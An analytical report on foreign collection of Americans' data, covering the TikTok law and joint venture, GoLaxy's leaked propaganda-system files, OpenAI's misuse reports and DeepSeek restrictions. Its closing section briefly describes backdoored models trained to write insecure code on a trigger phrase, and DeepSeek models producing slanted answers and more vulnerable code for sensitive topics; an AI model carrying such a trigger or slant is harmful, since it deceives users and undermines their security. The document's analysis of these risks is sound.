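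TikTok argued that fear of propaganda had tainted the whole law. The justices said Congress would have passed it over data collection concerns alone, so they didn't rule on whether preventing covert manipulation was a legitimate reason for the law. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed that. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. He also seriously doubted that the law was neutral about content, but thought the government's interest in protecting data was strong enough to justify it either way.

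TikTok's lawyers did not deny that the government had a good reason to keep the data from China. They argued that China was unlikely to demand it because it had easier ways to get the same information. The justices gave this argument little weight. They held that courts owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, especially on national security, and that lawmakers may act on a reasonable inference without full proof. The inference here rested on China's long record of collecting data sets on Americans. It was enough that China might use ByteDance to get the data, even if it had not yet done so. The justices relied on the public record and did not consider the classified evidence.

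The ruling therefore establishes that Congress could reasonably fear the harm, but provides little evidence of how probable it was. The dangers the justices mentioned were tracking federal employees, blackmail and corporate espionage, all of which require profiles of identifiable people. The justices did not discuss whether China could use the data to model American opinion.

### Would the law cover an AI assistant?

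PAFACA automatically covers ByteDance's apps, so the company's chatbot Doubao would fall under the ban if it were offered to Americans. Another company's app is covered only if the president finds, after a public notice and a report to Congress, that it poses a significant threat to national security. Its operator must also be a "covered company" controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, which rules out American and French assistants.

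Under the Act, a covered company runs an app that has more than a million monthly users and lets them create accounts to "generate, share, and view" content. The app must also allow at least one user to produce or distribute content that other users can see, and at least one to view what others have made.

An assistant does not meet these tests if users cannot see each other's conversations, however many users it has. The railway engineer in Lyon, for example, shares his blood test with the operator but not with other users. Read literally, the law does not cover a Chinese chatbot of this kind unless ByteDance runs it.

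A chatbot could fall under the Act if it let users turn a chat into a public link, join group chats, or browse a gallery of pictures that other users have made. The Act's test is whether an app enables users to see each other's content, with no minimum for how often they do. Read literally, this would cover a large Chinese assistant with a share button. A court might instead decide that Congress had social networks in mind and that an incidental feature doesn't make a chatbot one. The operator could also avoid the dispute by removing the button, and would still collect the same data.

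The Act's definition covers services where users see each other's posts, which fits the charge that TikTok could spread propaganda. But the Supreme Court upheld the law because of the risk from data collection, and a private AI assistant may pose a greater risk of that kind, since people explain their problems to it. TikTok's lawyers similarly argued that the Act ignored other apps just as able to collect Americans' data. The justices replied that Congress need not solve a whole problem at once. They also limited their reasoning to TikTok, so a ban on a foreign assistant would need its own justification. Other legal tools could apply to such an assistant, including the restrictions that several governments have placed on DeepSeek and the American rules on sending bulk personal data abroad.

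### The 2026 joint venture

The law's deadline was 19 January 2025. TikTok stopped working in the United States the night before and returned within a day, after Donald Trump promised to delay the ban. As president he issued five extensions, although the law allowed only one, of up to 90 days, and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) criticised the attorney general's letters assuring Apple, Google, Oracle and others that they could keep doing business with TikTok. Rozenshtein interpreted the letters as a claim that the president may set aside Congress's foreign policy laws when they are inconvenient.

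On 22 January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the American service. ByteDance holds 19.9% of it, just under the Act's 20% threshold for foreign control. Oracle, Silver Lake (an American investment firm) and MGX (an investment company backed by the United Arab Emirates) hold 15% each. Other investors, including the computer executive Michael Dell and affiliates of Susquehanna and General Atlantic, hold the remaining 35.1%.

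Fortune (2026) observed that the arrangement largely follows the outline of Project Texas. Ownership is the main change.

| | Project Texas (proposed) | Joint venture (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | ByteDance | Mostly American investors; ByteDance 19.9% |
| American user data | Oracle's cloud | Oracle's cloud |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance's, with Oracle inspecting the code | ByteDance's, under licence; the venture retrains it on American data |
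| Board | Independent, for the data subsidiary | Majority American, with TikTok's global chief executive as a member |
| Advertising and online shopping | ByteDance | ByteDance subsidiaries in the United States |

The Trump administration considers the security problem solved. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that an older ban on TikTok on federal phones no longer applied. It read "owned by ByteDance" to mean a controlling stake, and reasoned that ByteDance no longer develops the app because the venture is retraining the algorithm. Its account of how the venture works relies on a letter from the venture's general counsel. Techdirt mocked the reading of "owned" in *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026). In August the White House budget office withdrew its guidance on the ban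 and told agencies that they may use TikTok on government devices (Vought, *Rescission of M-23-13*, 2026).

Retraining changes what the algorithm learns about Americans' viewing preferences, but ByteDance's code still determines which signals count and whether some subjects get a penalty. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank that had supported the law in court, objected that ByteDance keeps control of the source code and might still manipulate content through it. It added that earlier audits had already failed because the code was so large. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* argues that Oracle can examine what the algorithm does but cannot by itself change it or block updates from ByteDance. The licence also appears hard to reconcile with the Act's ban on cooperating over the algorithm.

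Two investors in rival companies have asked the appeals court in Washington to declare the deal unlawful, and a former ByteDance employee has joined them under a pseudonym. Their filing, Ballou's *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), alleges that the American app still shares software, AI models and staff with ByteDance's TikTok. It also says the American app has resumed collecting precise GPS locations, which it describes as the feature ByteDance once used to track journalists, but ByteDance's 2022 account mentioned IP addresses, which are much less exact. The government argues that the case should be dismissed because the plaintiffs sued too late and have no injury that entitles them to sue. The case was still open in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, and no court has tested the employee's claims.

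The employee says that the venture's data scientists are mostly new and need help from ByteDance staff, some of them in China, to write their database searches, and that they often send those staff the results. He alleges that ByteDance therefore still sees American user data in aggregated form. Aggregated data, such as totals of what people of each age in each state are watching, could be enough to build a population model.

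## GoLaxy and other Chinese firms that profile foreign publics

ByteDance collects data on Americans through an app they chose to install. Other Chinese firms have profiled foreigners without an app of their own, mostly by copying people's public posts. The two best known, Zhenhua Data and GoLaxy, came to light through leaks.

Zhenhua was a small company in Shenzhen that kept the Overseas Key Information Database. Christopher Balding, an American economist who had taught in Shenzhen, obtained a leaked copy and passed it to Internet 2.0, a cybersecurity firm in Canberra. Newspapers in several countries reported on it in September 2020. The database covered about 2.4 million people, but Internet 2.0 could recover only around 250,000 records, including some 52,000 on Americans and 35,000 on Australians, many of them politicians, military officers, executives and their relatives. Most of the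 material came from social media, news reports and commercial databases, though Balding estimated that 10 to 20% did not come from public sources. Zhenhua replied that it only combined public data and denied any link to the Chinese government.

Zhenhua collected profiles of people it considered important, which reveal very little about what the rest of a country thinks. GoLaxy wanted both to find influential people and to track the mood of the public as a whole.

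### The GoLaxy documents

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of Chinese documents. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he pasted passages into a language model to find out what they were, then brought in Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin. The two described the files that August in a New York Times essay, reprinted as The Salt Lake Tribune's *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). They later released the files through a Vanderbilt archive as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

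The files apparently came from an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). They include sales scripts, software specifications, planning slides and a report for clients. Most of the dated files are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

A research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. Government bodies ultimately own almost a third of it, and its largest shareholder is Sugon, a supercomputer maker on an American export blacklist, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025). GoLaxy told the Times that it was a "purely independent commercial enterprise". After the newspaper contacted it, the firm began deleting references to its national security work from its website.

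In a pitch to the academy's leaders, GoLaxy wrote that China's main spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, already used parts of its system, as did military intelligence and the government's Hong Kong office. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* reports that Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, found more clients in a project overview, including the Taiwan Affairs Office and Unit 61716, a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. The partners include subsidiaries of the technology companies iFlytek and Baidu. A contractor has good reason to exaggerate its client list, but former American officials told The New York Times that US spy agencies had information confirming the firm's work for Chinese intelligence.

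### From public posts to fake people

GoLaxy calls its system GoPro, or the Smart Propaganda System. According to the pitch, the software first gathers news and social media posts and picks out the day's political events. It then finds the people driving each argument and profiles their habits, politics and opinions. Next, it helps staff write replies, for example by rewording one draft several ways. Finally, it publishes the replies through fake accounts, each of which behaves according to a persona with a nationality, a language, interests and political views.

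In their essay, Goldstein and Benson described "dynamic psychological profiles" of a person's values, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities. A database design in GoLaxy's files is much simpler, with columns for name, sex, birthday, location, email address, and numbers of followers, posts and comments. A page on each person also shows how active they are and which keywords and topics they use. None of this measures personality, but the design covers only one module and another team supplied the analysis behind it, so richer profiles may exist elsewhere.

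The firm also had far less access to Facebook, where most people restrict who can see their posts, than to X. The New York Times found references to four million posts from X but only 10,000 from Facebook.

GoLaxy told the academy that it had "hundreds" of humanlike accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram. Doublethink Lab has identified four that it confidently attributes to the firm, partly because GoLaxy engineers had followed or befriended two of them. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) reports that the accounts researchers found were at an early stage and not yet running sophisticated campaigns, and that the company struggled to create fake people on Facebook and was short of money.

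The working papers are generally more modest than the pitch. A sales plan for 2020 gave the security division a target of 42 million yuan, or about $6 million, and three of its five salespeople had yet to be hired. In one version of the pitch, GoLaxy itself admitted that it had no dedicated state funding and had taken only the first step of a long march. These admissions are several years old, and language models have improved greatly since. Their better writing removes what Ohlberg considers a serious constraint on Chinese operations, the shortage of staff who write foreign languages well, but it doesn't stop Facebook from detecting fake accounts.

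### Hong Kong and Taiwan

When Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, GoLaxy monitored 180,000 Twitter users there. It wrote that it had narrowed them down to more than 3,000 key participants and over 100 opinion leaders in debates over the law and a planned American visit to Taiwan. According to The New York Times, it then pushed messages that played down public opposition to the law. The 180,000 accounts equal about 2.4% of Hong Kong's population, and Twitter users are not typical of the rest, so they are a poor basis for a population model but useful for finding prominent critics.

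GoLaxy came closer to modelling a public in its work on Taiwan. Its weekly report for 25 November to 1 December 2023, six weeks before the presidential election, covered 634,448 items, of which 94,791 were posts and the rest were reactions such as comments, likes and views. News media produced 70% of the posts. The report described which stories helped each candidate, much as a press review would, and took its voting-intention figures from published polls.

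They were broadly right that the election would become a contest between the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) and the Chinese Nationalist Party (KMT), which favours closer ties with China. But they thought that Ko Wen-je, the third candidate, would probably be pushed to the margins. He won 26% of the vote, and his party held the balance of power in the new legislature.

GoLaxy recommended mobilising an "internet army" to counter the DPP's charge that the KMT would sell out Taiwan. The documents do not show whether anyone acted on this, or whether GoPro generated and distributed any messages during the campaign. The DPP kept the presidency but lost its legislative majority. Former officials and experts disagree about whether the Chinese effort made any difference.

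GoLaxy's data on Taiwan extends beyond social media, according to a Doublethink Lab analysis that Taipei Times (2026) reported in March. Its database holds detailed files on 170 politicians and information on 75 parties, 13,000 religious groups and nearly 24,000 civic organisations. Users can search, for example, for politicians who organise campaigns against China in a particular town. One project would use at least 50,000 news articles to sort prominent people into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 in each group. Another involved at least 100 virtual characters speaking Mandarin, Taiwanese or English. Taipei Times describes these characters as already created, but The Online Citizen describes them as planned.

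The database also contains about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every resident of Taiwan. They came from "closed sources", which is hard to reconcile with GoLaxy's statement that its products are "mainly based on open-source data". The firm may have bought them, since a seller on a hacking forum offered a set of about this size in 2022, but nobody has shown that the two sets are the same. The records would be useful for linking an account or a name in the news to an actual person and address, though they do not reveal opinions.

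Japan's Yomiuri Shimbun concluded from the documents that China was also preparing propaganda for Taiwan's 2026 local elections and 2028 presidential election, according to Taipei Times (2025).

### The files on Americans

GoLaxy tracked at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. The members of Congress named in the documents were all Republicans. GoLaxy also tracked about 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of Donald Trump, as well as journalists and scholars.

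Sources disagree on how many US lawmakers GoLaxy has files on. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports 117 sitting lawmakers, and the Times reports 117 current and former ones. But The Online Citizen's account of the Doublethink Lab analysis refers to all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had 535 voting seats. These could be two different lists, or someone may have misunderstood the number. How detailed the files are and what GoLaxy does with them are also unclear.

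GoLaxy planned to rely on Americans' own research for information about the American public at large. A specification from March 2024 includes a template for following a US presidential election. The template would take the schedule and results from ABC News, donations from the Federal Election Commission, forecasts from polls and betting sites, and descriptions of each side's supporters from American polling firms. GoLaxy had not yet chosen some of the sources. The specification contains little about the system's more advanced intelligence analysis beyond a note that the requirements were undecided.

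GoLaxy denied building a bot network or psychological profiling tools, doing any work on Hong Kong or Taiwan, or specially collecting data on American officials. The first two denials are hard to reconcile with its own pitch and weekly report. Former American officials told The New York Times that they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy influence operation in the United States.

It is much harder to establish whether such operations change anyone's mind. During China's Covid lockdowns, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of the government's pandemic policy. Public opposition later forced Beijing to abandon that policy. Defense One reported that American intelligence agencies tracked foreign influence campaigns before the 2024 election but never assessed their effect, because doing so would have required analysts to comb through Americans' social media posts.

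### Cognitive domain operations

This kind of work matters to the Chinese military because its writers treat the human mind as a domain of war, alongside land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. "Cognitive domain operations" are meant to weaken an opponent's will to fight by changing how its leaders, soldiers and public understand a conflict. The idea grew out of older doctrines of psychological and public opinion warfare.

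GoLaxy used this language in a proposal for a larger project, which would include a map of the cognitive battlefield, a stock of "intelligent weapons" for opinion warfare and a range for testing them. The project would target hostile individuals, "sub-stable" groups and the general public, so it would need both profiles and a population model. The proposal describes what GoLaxy hoped to build, and is not evidence that the military paid for it.

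GoLaxy justified its request for money for the project by citing real Western precedents, including research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a covert social network that the US government's aid agency had run in Cuba. It also credited Cambridge Analytica, a British contractor with an inflated reputation, with helping to elect Trump and playing an important part in Brexit and Ukraine's Orange Revolution. The Orange Revolution took place in 2004, years before Cambridge Analytica existed, and the British regulator that searched the firm's servers found no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum.

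GoLaxy has many competitors. Ohlberg describes a large Chinese industry that monitors public opinion for local governments, courts and hospitals, which have had to respond quickly to online criticism since a government directive in 2016. Some of these firms now cover Western platforms too, often because their clients worry about what Chinese people post there.

### What ChatGPT's users gave away

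OpenAI has discovered similar work because people asked ChatGPT to help with it. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a user who wanted promotional material for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs classed as high-risk. Others asked who was funding an X account critical of Beijing and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which did not include the answers. OpenAI banned the accounts but could not tell whether either system was built.

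The same report covers an influence operation that OpenAI named "Nine—emdash Line", after China's "nine-dash line" claim in the South China Sea and the long dashes common in AI-written text. Its operators used ChatGPT to write posts attacking the president of the Philippines, Vietnam's environmental record and Hong Kong democracy activists, and a few posts about American politics. Most of the posts got little or no response, and often the only replies came from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI put the operation in the second of six categories on an impact scale, meaning it was active on several platforms but had not spread beyond them to real communities.

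In February 2026 OpenAI described a much larger effort. A user who appeared to be linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations against critics at home and abroad. According to one draft, a single province had 300 operators, and others had similar teams. OpenAI concluded that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The operators also ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own machines to write content and to monitor and profile their targets. The user had earlier asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025, and ChatGPT refused. The operators seem to have gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, with little visible success.

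The June 2026 report concerned campaigns aimed at Americans. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026), Chinese-speaking users asked ChatGPT for slogans and cartoons against Trump's trade and technology policies, and this material later appeared on X. The users also tried to stir up the American debate about data centres. OpenAI judged that the campaigns had little or no effect.

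These reports are a biased sample because OpenAI can catch only people who use its service, and a careful operator would run an open-weight model on a private computer. But the small audiences they describe suggest that finding people willing to listen is harder than producing the text. A population model might help with that if it identified the right audience and grievance. Experiments can test whether knowing the audience makes AI-written messages more persuasive.

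### What chat logs would add

Nothing in the Zhenhua or GoLaxy leaks indicates that either firm had chat logs from an AI assistant. GoLaxy uses DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model, but that does not give it access to chats in the DeepSeek app.

Geedge Networks, a Chinese maker of censorship and surveillance equipment, works with more private data. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Geedge researchers explored using language models to turn intercepted internet traffic and location records into behavioural profiles of people the authorities considered harmful. It is unclear how well this works, and a shortage of advanced chips appears to have slowed the effort. Geedge has exported its systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, though its leaked files do not show data flowing back to China. AI assistants normally encrypt their traffic, so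 someone intercepting it may see that a person uses one, but not what they type.

Chat logs could fill a gap that GoLaxy identified in its own work. In a set of planning slides, the company listed a lack of "special data" among its difficulties, along with analysis that was too shallow and had too little inside information. It did not define "special data", but public posts are a limited source because they come disproportionately from people who want an audience and often leave out the reason for an opinion.

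In the Taiwan report, GoLaxy found that only 6% of the online response was positive when the KMT's candidate proposed letting mainland Chinese students work on the island. GoLaxy could not tell how many voters opposed the plan, or whether they feared for their wages, worried about spies or disliked the candidate. A Chinese AI assistant's logs might include thousands of people who never post about politics but asked what the plan would do to starting salaries. The logs would be skewed too, because the Taiwanese most suspicious of China are presumably the least likely to use a Chinese assistant.

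In the clearest public example so far of chat logs exposing a foreign state's affairs, an American company learned about China rather than the reverse. The company found out how many operators a Chinese province employed for covert work because one of the people involved wanted help with a status report.

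## DeepSeek and the governments that restricted it

DeepSeek has the kind of chat logs that GoLaxy lacked. The company is based in Hangzhou and financed by a Chinese hedge fund. It launched its app in January 2025, and by the end of the month the app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Regulators in Europe and South Korea soon asked where the app was sending users' conversations.

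Governments have often restricted "DeepSeek" without separating the assistant from the company's open-weight models, though the two expose users to quite different risks.

### Where a message to DeepSeek goes

DeepSeek's current privacy policy, dated 10 February 2026, lists the data the company uses to run its service for Europeans: whatever they type, their account details, their messages to the company, device and network data, logs, location and cookies (DeepSeek, 2026). The University of Alberta's assessment, *DeepSeek*, also lists uploaded files and keystroke patterns, the rhythm of a person's typing, which can help to recognise them.

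DeepSeek says it will "directly collect, process and store" personal data in China. It keeps what users type for as long as they have an account and may keep data for other reasons, such as improving the service or defending a legal claim. Users can delete their chat history in the settings.

Others who may receive the data include DeepSeek's service providers, other companies in its group and anyone who buys the business. DeepSeek also reserves the right to share data with police and "public authorities" if it believes in good faith that this is necessary. Such clauses are common in the industry, but the risk they pose depends on which authorities can ask for data and whether the company could refuse. Under China's intelligence law, it is doubtful that DeepSeek could refuse.

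The policy does not cover people who use another company's product built on DeepSeek's paid interface for developers. DeepSeek leaves it to the developer to tell users what happens to their data. Someone using a homework app, for example, could therefore send text to DeepSeek's servers without having heard of DeepSeek.

Under its 2026 policy, DeepSeek still stores personal data in China, as it did under the policy BGR quoted in January 2025. Other terms have changed since the version of 14 February 2025, in which DeepSeek (2025) first set out its terms after the Italian ban. The policy now allows group companies to use personal data to train foundation models, the large general models behind DeepSeek's products. DeepSeek may also now use Europeans' account details, location and cookies, as well as what they type, to improve and train its technology.

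DeepSeek also added a warning telling users not to give it sensitive data, such as details of their health, religion or immigration status. If the railway engineer in Lyon pasted his blood test into DeepSeek despite the warning, the company would still have the results.

In February 2025 the Canadian security firm Feroot found code in DeepSeek's web login that could send information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company under limited US sanctions. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to tie the chatbot more directly to the Chinese state than previously known. The researchers saw no data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America, but they could not tell whether other users' data was sent there.

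### Italy's order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. It asked what personal data the company collected, where the data came from, what legal basis the company had for using it, and whether it was stored in China. DeepSeek had 20 days to reply. It replied within two, saying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

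The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, even if they have no office there. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

DeepSeek has since acted more as if it accepts the GDPR. Its February 2025 privacy policy had a section for Europeans that gave a legal basis for each use of their data, and its 2026 policy names a representative in the EU, which the GDPR generally requires of companies without an office there. The Italian order had no end date and appears to still be in force. In January 2026, Italy's competition authority closed a separate case about whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers might be false, after accepting the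 company's promises to improve its warnings.

Other European authorities did less. Lithuania's data protection inspectorate, the SDPI, warned residents in early 2025 that institutions outside the EU might gain access to their data, and said it was working with its counterparts in other countries. A company with a main office in an EU country deals mostly with that country's authority. DeepSeek has no such office, so each national authority has to bring its own case.

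### South Korea's suspension

The South Korean case produced the most specific finding about where users' prompts went. The Personal Information Protection Commission began its inquiry at the end of January 2025. DeepSeek admitted that it had partly neglected Korean law, and on 15 February it withdrew the app from Korean app stores at the commission's suggestion. People who already had the app could keep using it.

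In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without asking for consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. One recipient was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Volcano had received users' prompts and information about their devices and networks.

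DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services to improve security and the app's interface. The commission saw no need for DeepSeek to send Volcano prompts for that purpose. DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April, and the commission told it to have Volcano destroy the prompts it had already received. Outsiders have no practical way to check whether Volcano did so.

Volcano, a second Chinese company, therefore held prompts from Korean users who had not been told. The commission did not find that Volcano had passed them to ByteDance's other businesses or to the Chinese state. Cloud companies routinely process other firms' data, and that may well be all Volcano was doing. Still, each additional company that holds the prompts is another that an intelligence agency could approach for them.

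The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April with a revised policy and a way for users to keep their prompts out of training. DeepSeek still processes Korean users' data in China. The commission's objections concerned disclosure, consent and unnecessary sharing, which a company can fix without moving its servers. Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries had already blocked DeepSeek on government computers that February, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

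### Why China fails the European test

European law is harder to satisfy because compliance also depends on the laws of the country that receives the data. Under Chapter V of the GDPR, a company may send personal data out of the EU only if the data keep their protection. Companies can meet this condition in three main ways.

The simplest legal basis for transferring personal data out of the EU is an "adequacy decision", in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Japan and South Korea have one, and companies in the United States can qualify under a disputed arrangement, but China has none.

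Without such a decision, the sender can rely on safeguards under Article 46, usually a standard contract in which the recipient promises to follow European rules. But a contract doesn't bind the recipient's government, so the EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that the sender must check whether local law would force the recipient to break its promises. If it would, the sender must add further protection or stop sending the data. Encryption can help if only the sender has the key, but this doesn't work for an AI assistant, which needs the unencrypted question to answer it.

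Article 49 allows exceptions, for example when a person has explicitly consented after being told of the risks. Regulators interpret these exceptions narrowly and don't accept them as a basis for sending millions of people's conversations abroad every day.

China's difficulty is with the second route. Its 2021 privacy law gives people European-style rights against companies but leaves the security agencies wide powers, and foreigners can't realistically challenge the use of those powers in an independent court. Ireland's Data Protection Commission applied this reasoning to TikTok in May 2025 and fined it €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data remotely. TikTok had conceded in its own assessment that Chinese laws on terrorism, espionage and intelligence differed materially from European standards. It has appealed.

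DeepSeek has a possible defence that TikTok lacked. According to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, a "transfer" requires one organisation to send data to another. If a woman in Italy types her address into a Singaporean shop's website, she gives the shop her data herself, so Chapter V does not apply. DeepSeek's European users also type directly into a service run from Hangzhou. DeepSeek's 2025 policy told Europeans that their data might reach its Chinese servers either directly from them or through a transfer. The 2026 version replaced that sentence with a statement that DeepSeek collects the data directly in China, though it still promises safeguards for transfers where the law requires them. The new wording supports this defence, but that may be a coincidence.

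The defence probably covers only DeepSeek's direct collection of data from users. If DeepSeek then passes a European's prompts to another company in China, as it passed Koreans' prompts to Volcano, that would count as a transfer. The rest of the GDPR, including the duty to keep data secure, also applies to data collected directly. Under the board's guidelines, a company may have to conclude that it can't lawfully process data in a country whose authorities have excessive access.

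### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, considered it unlawful for DeepSeek to pass German users' data to Chinese contractors and store it in China. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to meet the EU's conditions for such transfers, stop them, or withdraw its apps from the German app stores, but DeepSeek did none of these.

A fine would have been hard to collect from a company with no office in the EU. Instead, on 27 June, Kamp reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A platform that receives such a notice must examine it promptly and decide what to do. It can reject the notice, but if a court later finds that the content was illegal, the platform can't claim it didn't know about it.

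Neither company is known to have removed the app from its German store as a result. Even if they had, Germans could still have used the website. The regulator used the notice to try to enforce European law through two American companies because it had no power over the Chinese one.

### The Homeland Security order

The United States, which has no general privacy law like the GDPR, began by restricting its own employees' use of DeepSeek. NASA banned it from the agency's devices and networks on 31 January 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports that the Commerce Department, the Navy and states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia took similar steps. Congress later barred the app from the intelligence agencies' national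 security systems, according to a summary in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws.

In 2026, the Department of Homeland Security extended the ban to all federal civilian agencies under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed to keep risky suppliers out of government systems. Under the act, a council of officials reviews a supplier and makes a recommendation. Homeland Security can then act on it for civilian agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025), while other departments decide for the military and the intelligence agencies.

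The public learned of the order only in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the official notice at length, dates the order to 24 July. Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates it to 26 June, but other reports also say July. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have. They had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. If the order was issued on 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared in the Federal Register.

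Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, gave several reasons. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have broad powers to access private companies' systems. The hosted service collects personal information and may "digitally fingerprint" users, recognising a device by its combination of settings. Prompts from officials or contractors might carry sensitive information to China, where it "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs", alone or combined with public data. Mullin also cited research that found serious security flaws in the iPhone app, and warned that the models themselves might contain malware.

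Mullin's reasons concern what could happen, and he did not allege that China had obtained any official's chats. Johnson points out that some of Mullin's concerns about privacy and mass data collection could also apply to American models.

The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This seems to include a tool that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on a server in Virginia and sends nothing to China, although most of Mullin's reasons would not apply to it. It is less clear whether the order covers a model that another company trained on DeepSeek's answers. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that agencies may struggle to find even the products that are plainly covered.

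The order does not cover private use. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the rules behind it do not require anyone outside the federal government to remove a product, except contractors to the extent that an order applies to them. An American can still install the app and tell it about her divorce. The order therefore protects government secrets and makes officials harder to profile, but it does almost nothing to stop someone from building a model of the American population.

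China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that Beijing opposed "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and would protect Chinese companies' rights, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). When other governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, the ministry had gone further and said that China never asks companies to collect or store data illegally. That statement does not cover legal requests, and Chinese law allows the country's agencies to ask for a great deal.

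### Using DeepSeek without DeepSeek

A language model's weights are a very large file of numbers. A computer that has the file can produce answers without an internet connection, so DeepSeek learns nothing about the people who use the model this way. Microsoft has treated the DeepSeek app and the model differently. Its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use the app because it could put data at risk and spread propaganda. Yet Microsoft was offering DeepSeek's R1 model to customers on its own cloud.

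| | DeepSeek's app or website | DeepSeek model on an American company's cloud | DeepSeek model on the user's own computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives the prompts | DeepSeek | The cloud company | Nobody else |
| What a Chinese order to DeepSeek could obtain | Users' chats | No chats | No chats |
| Who can change the model after release | DeepSeek, without telling users | The cloud company | The user |
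| Slanted answers from training | Possible | Possible, unless someone retrains the model | Possible, unless the user retrains it |

The malware Mullin warned about could run from software that comes with the weights, but not from the usual file formats for the weights themselves, which hold only numbers. A more serious possibility is that the developer has trained the model to behave badly in certain situations, such as writing insecure code when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Such training is hard to detect by inspecting the weights.

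Political slant is easier to test for. China requires AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek's app applies a filter that can delete an answer while the user is reading it. Downloaded copies of the model don't include the filter, but some of the censorship is in the model itself.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested whether DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. It downloaded three of the models and ran them on its own servers, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers. When asked politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading party narratives four times as often as American models did. A later test of a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, found these narratives much more often in Chinese than in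 English, so a test in one language may not show what speakers of another will read.

The Commerce Department also promotes American AI abroad, so it has an interest in the result, but anyone can download the same models and repeat the test. The result is also what one would expect given Chinese regulation. The result does not show that the answers changed any reader's mind.

Political slant can affect a model's work on nonpolitical tasks. In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of cases when the request contained no politically sensitive words, but in 27% when the code was supposedly for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow the party line than deliberate sabotage.

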